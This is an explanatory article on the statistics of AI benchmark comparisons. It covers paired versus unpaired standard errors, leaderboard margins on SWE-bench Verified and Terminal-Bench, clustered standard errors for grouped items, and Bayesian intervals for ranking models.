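The first term is small if the models find the same items hard. Pairing doesn't affect the second term, because the models' attempts vary independently. Wang gives typical figures for the 164 problems of HumanEval at 50% accuracy.

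| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Many runs each, unpaired | 4 points | 8 points |
| One run each, paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Many runs each, paired | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Each method alone reduces the smallest detectable gap only a little, but together they cut it to a third or less of its original size. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a coding model from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference was an inconclusive 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, but 3.5 when Wang averaged each version over five consecutive stages of training.

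Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models run once on the same items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is close to the standard error of one model's score. For two agents near 32% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points isn't significant. All of this evidence comes from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

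Pairing requires item-by-item results for both models, which many developers don't publish. It also gives a result for each pair of models instead of a margin for each model, so it doesn't fit easily into a leaderboard. Wang criticizes the margins Terminal-Bench publishes because they reflect only the variation between runs. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has 87.4% ± 1.8 over 89 tasks. By the formula for a single run, the full 95% margin would be ±6.9 points. Five attempts per task would reduce that to ±3.1 at best, if every task were equally hard.

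The narrow margins are less misleading for comparisons between two entries, because both are tested on the same tasks. Even so, Snorkel AI overstates the certainty of the version 2.0 top ten when it writes that "the rank order is real", since the first two entries had overlapping scores of 84.7% ± 2.1 and 84.5% ± 2.6.

### Items that belong together

The calculations so far assume that items are independent, but often they aren't, because several questions share a passage or several bugs come from the same project. If a model's results within groups of $s$ items have a correlation of $r$, the variance of its score is $1+(s-1)r$ times what the usual formula gives. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, has 544 prompts in families of four. A correlation of 0.5 within families would make the standard error 1.6 times as large, as if there were only about 218 independent prompts.

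*Clustered standard errors*, which Evan Miller recommended for language-model evaluations in 2024, make this correction from the data. They are easy to calculate, but they require knowing which items belong together and are unreliable when there are few groups. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, with nearly half from Django. Wang's measurements don't include the correction, which Wang says could matter.

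Repeated attempts at the same item also form a group, so ten attempts at each of 500 items aren't 5,000 independent results. For a model with 34.4% accuracy, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, while the correct figure under Wang's curve is about 1.6.

### Bayesian intervals

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) treat each item's success probability as unknown and use the results to update a *prior*, or starting belief. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, a model that passes $c$ of $N$ attempts at an item has an estimated success probability of $(c+1)/(N+2)$. The model's score is the average of these estimates across items, and an exact formula gives its standard deviation.

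If a model passes all 30 problems in one run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score is certain. The Bayesian method gives a more reasonable standard error of about 4 points. But it also estimates the model's score at 67%, because the prior pulls the estimated pass rate for each problem towards 50%, and a single attempt is too little evidence to offset much of that pull.

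Hariri and colleagues prove that ranking models by their Bayesian estimate gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, provided that every model has the same number of attempts. If the numbers differ, the prior can change the order. A model that passes 80% of the items in one run gets an estimate of 60%, which ranks it below a model that averages 70% over ten runs and gets 67%. Evaluators can avoid this by converting the estimate back to the ordinary average and using the Bayesian method only for the interval.

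They tested the method on four sets of problems from mathematics contests, with 80 attempts at each problem. For one group of 11 models, the method's ranking settled into its final order after an average of 27 runs on one contest and 44 on another, while rankings by pass@k took 48 and 70. On a third contest, AIME 2025, the ranking often hadn't settled after 80 runs, and with 20 models it didn't settle on any of the four. The comparison is unfair to pass@k because the "final order" is the order by average accuracy over all 80 runs. Pass@k measures something else, so ranking a model higher because it does better with retries counts as an error.

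Intervals show which differences in rank to ignore. On AIME 2025, the 20 models have only 11 distinct ranks once ties are counted, with three models tied for third place and five for fifth. Ties are assigned by comparing each model with its neighbor in the ranking, so models at opposite ends of a tied group may still differ clearly. Hariri and colleagues also recommend declaring no winner when two intervals overlap. This is stricter than the usual 0.05 significance threshold, because two 95% intervals of equal width that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

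Older results, such as those from a previous version of the same model, can serve as the prior. In simulations, a few earlier attempts per item improved the ranking when there were few new attempts. With 8 or 16 earlier attempts per item, the old results began to outweigh the new ones, and the ranking became less accurate than with no earlier data.

These intervals cover only the variation between attempts at the same questions. In another simulation, two invented models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, and it took about 199 runs to rank them correctly 95% of the time. The next year's contest would have 30 different questions, and those runs would provide very little evidence about which model would do better on them.
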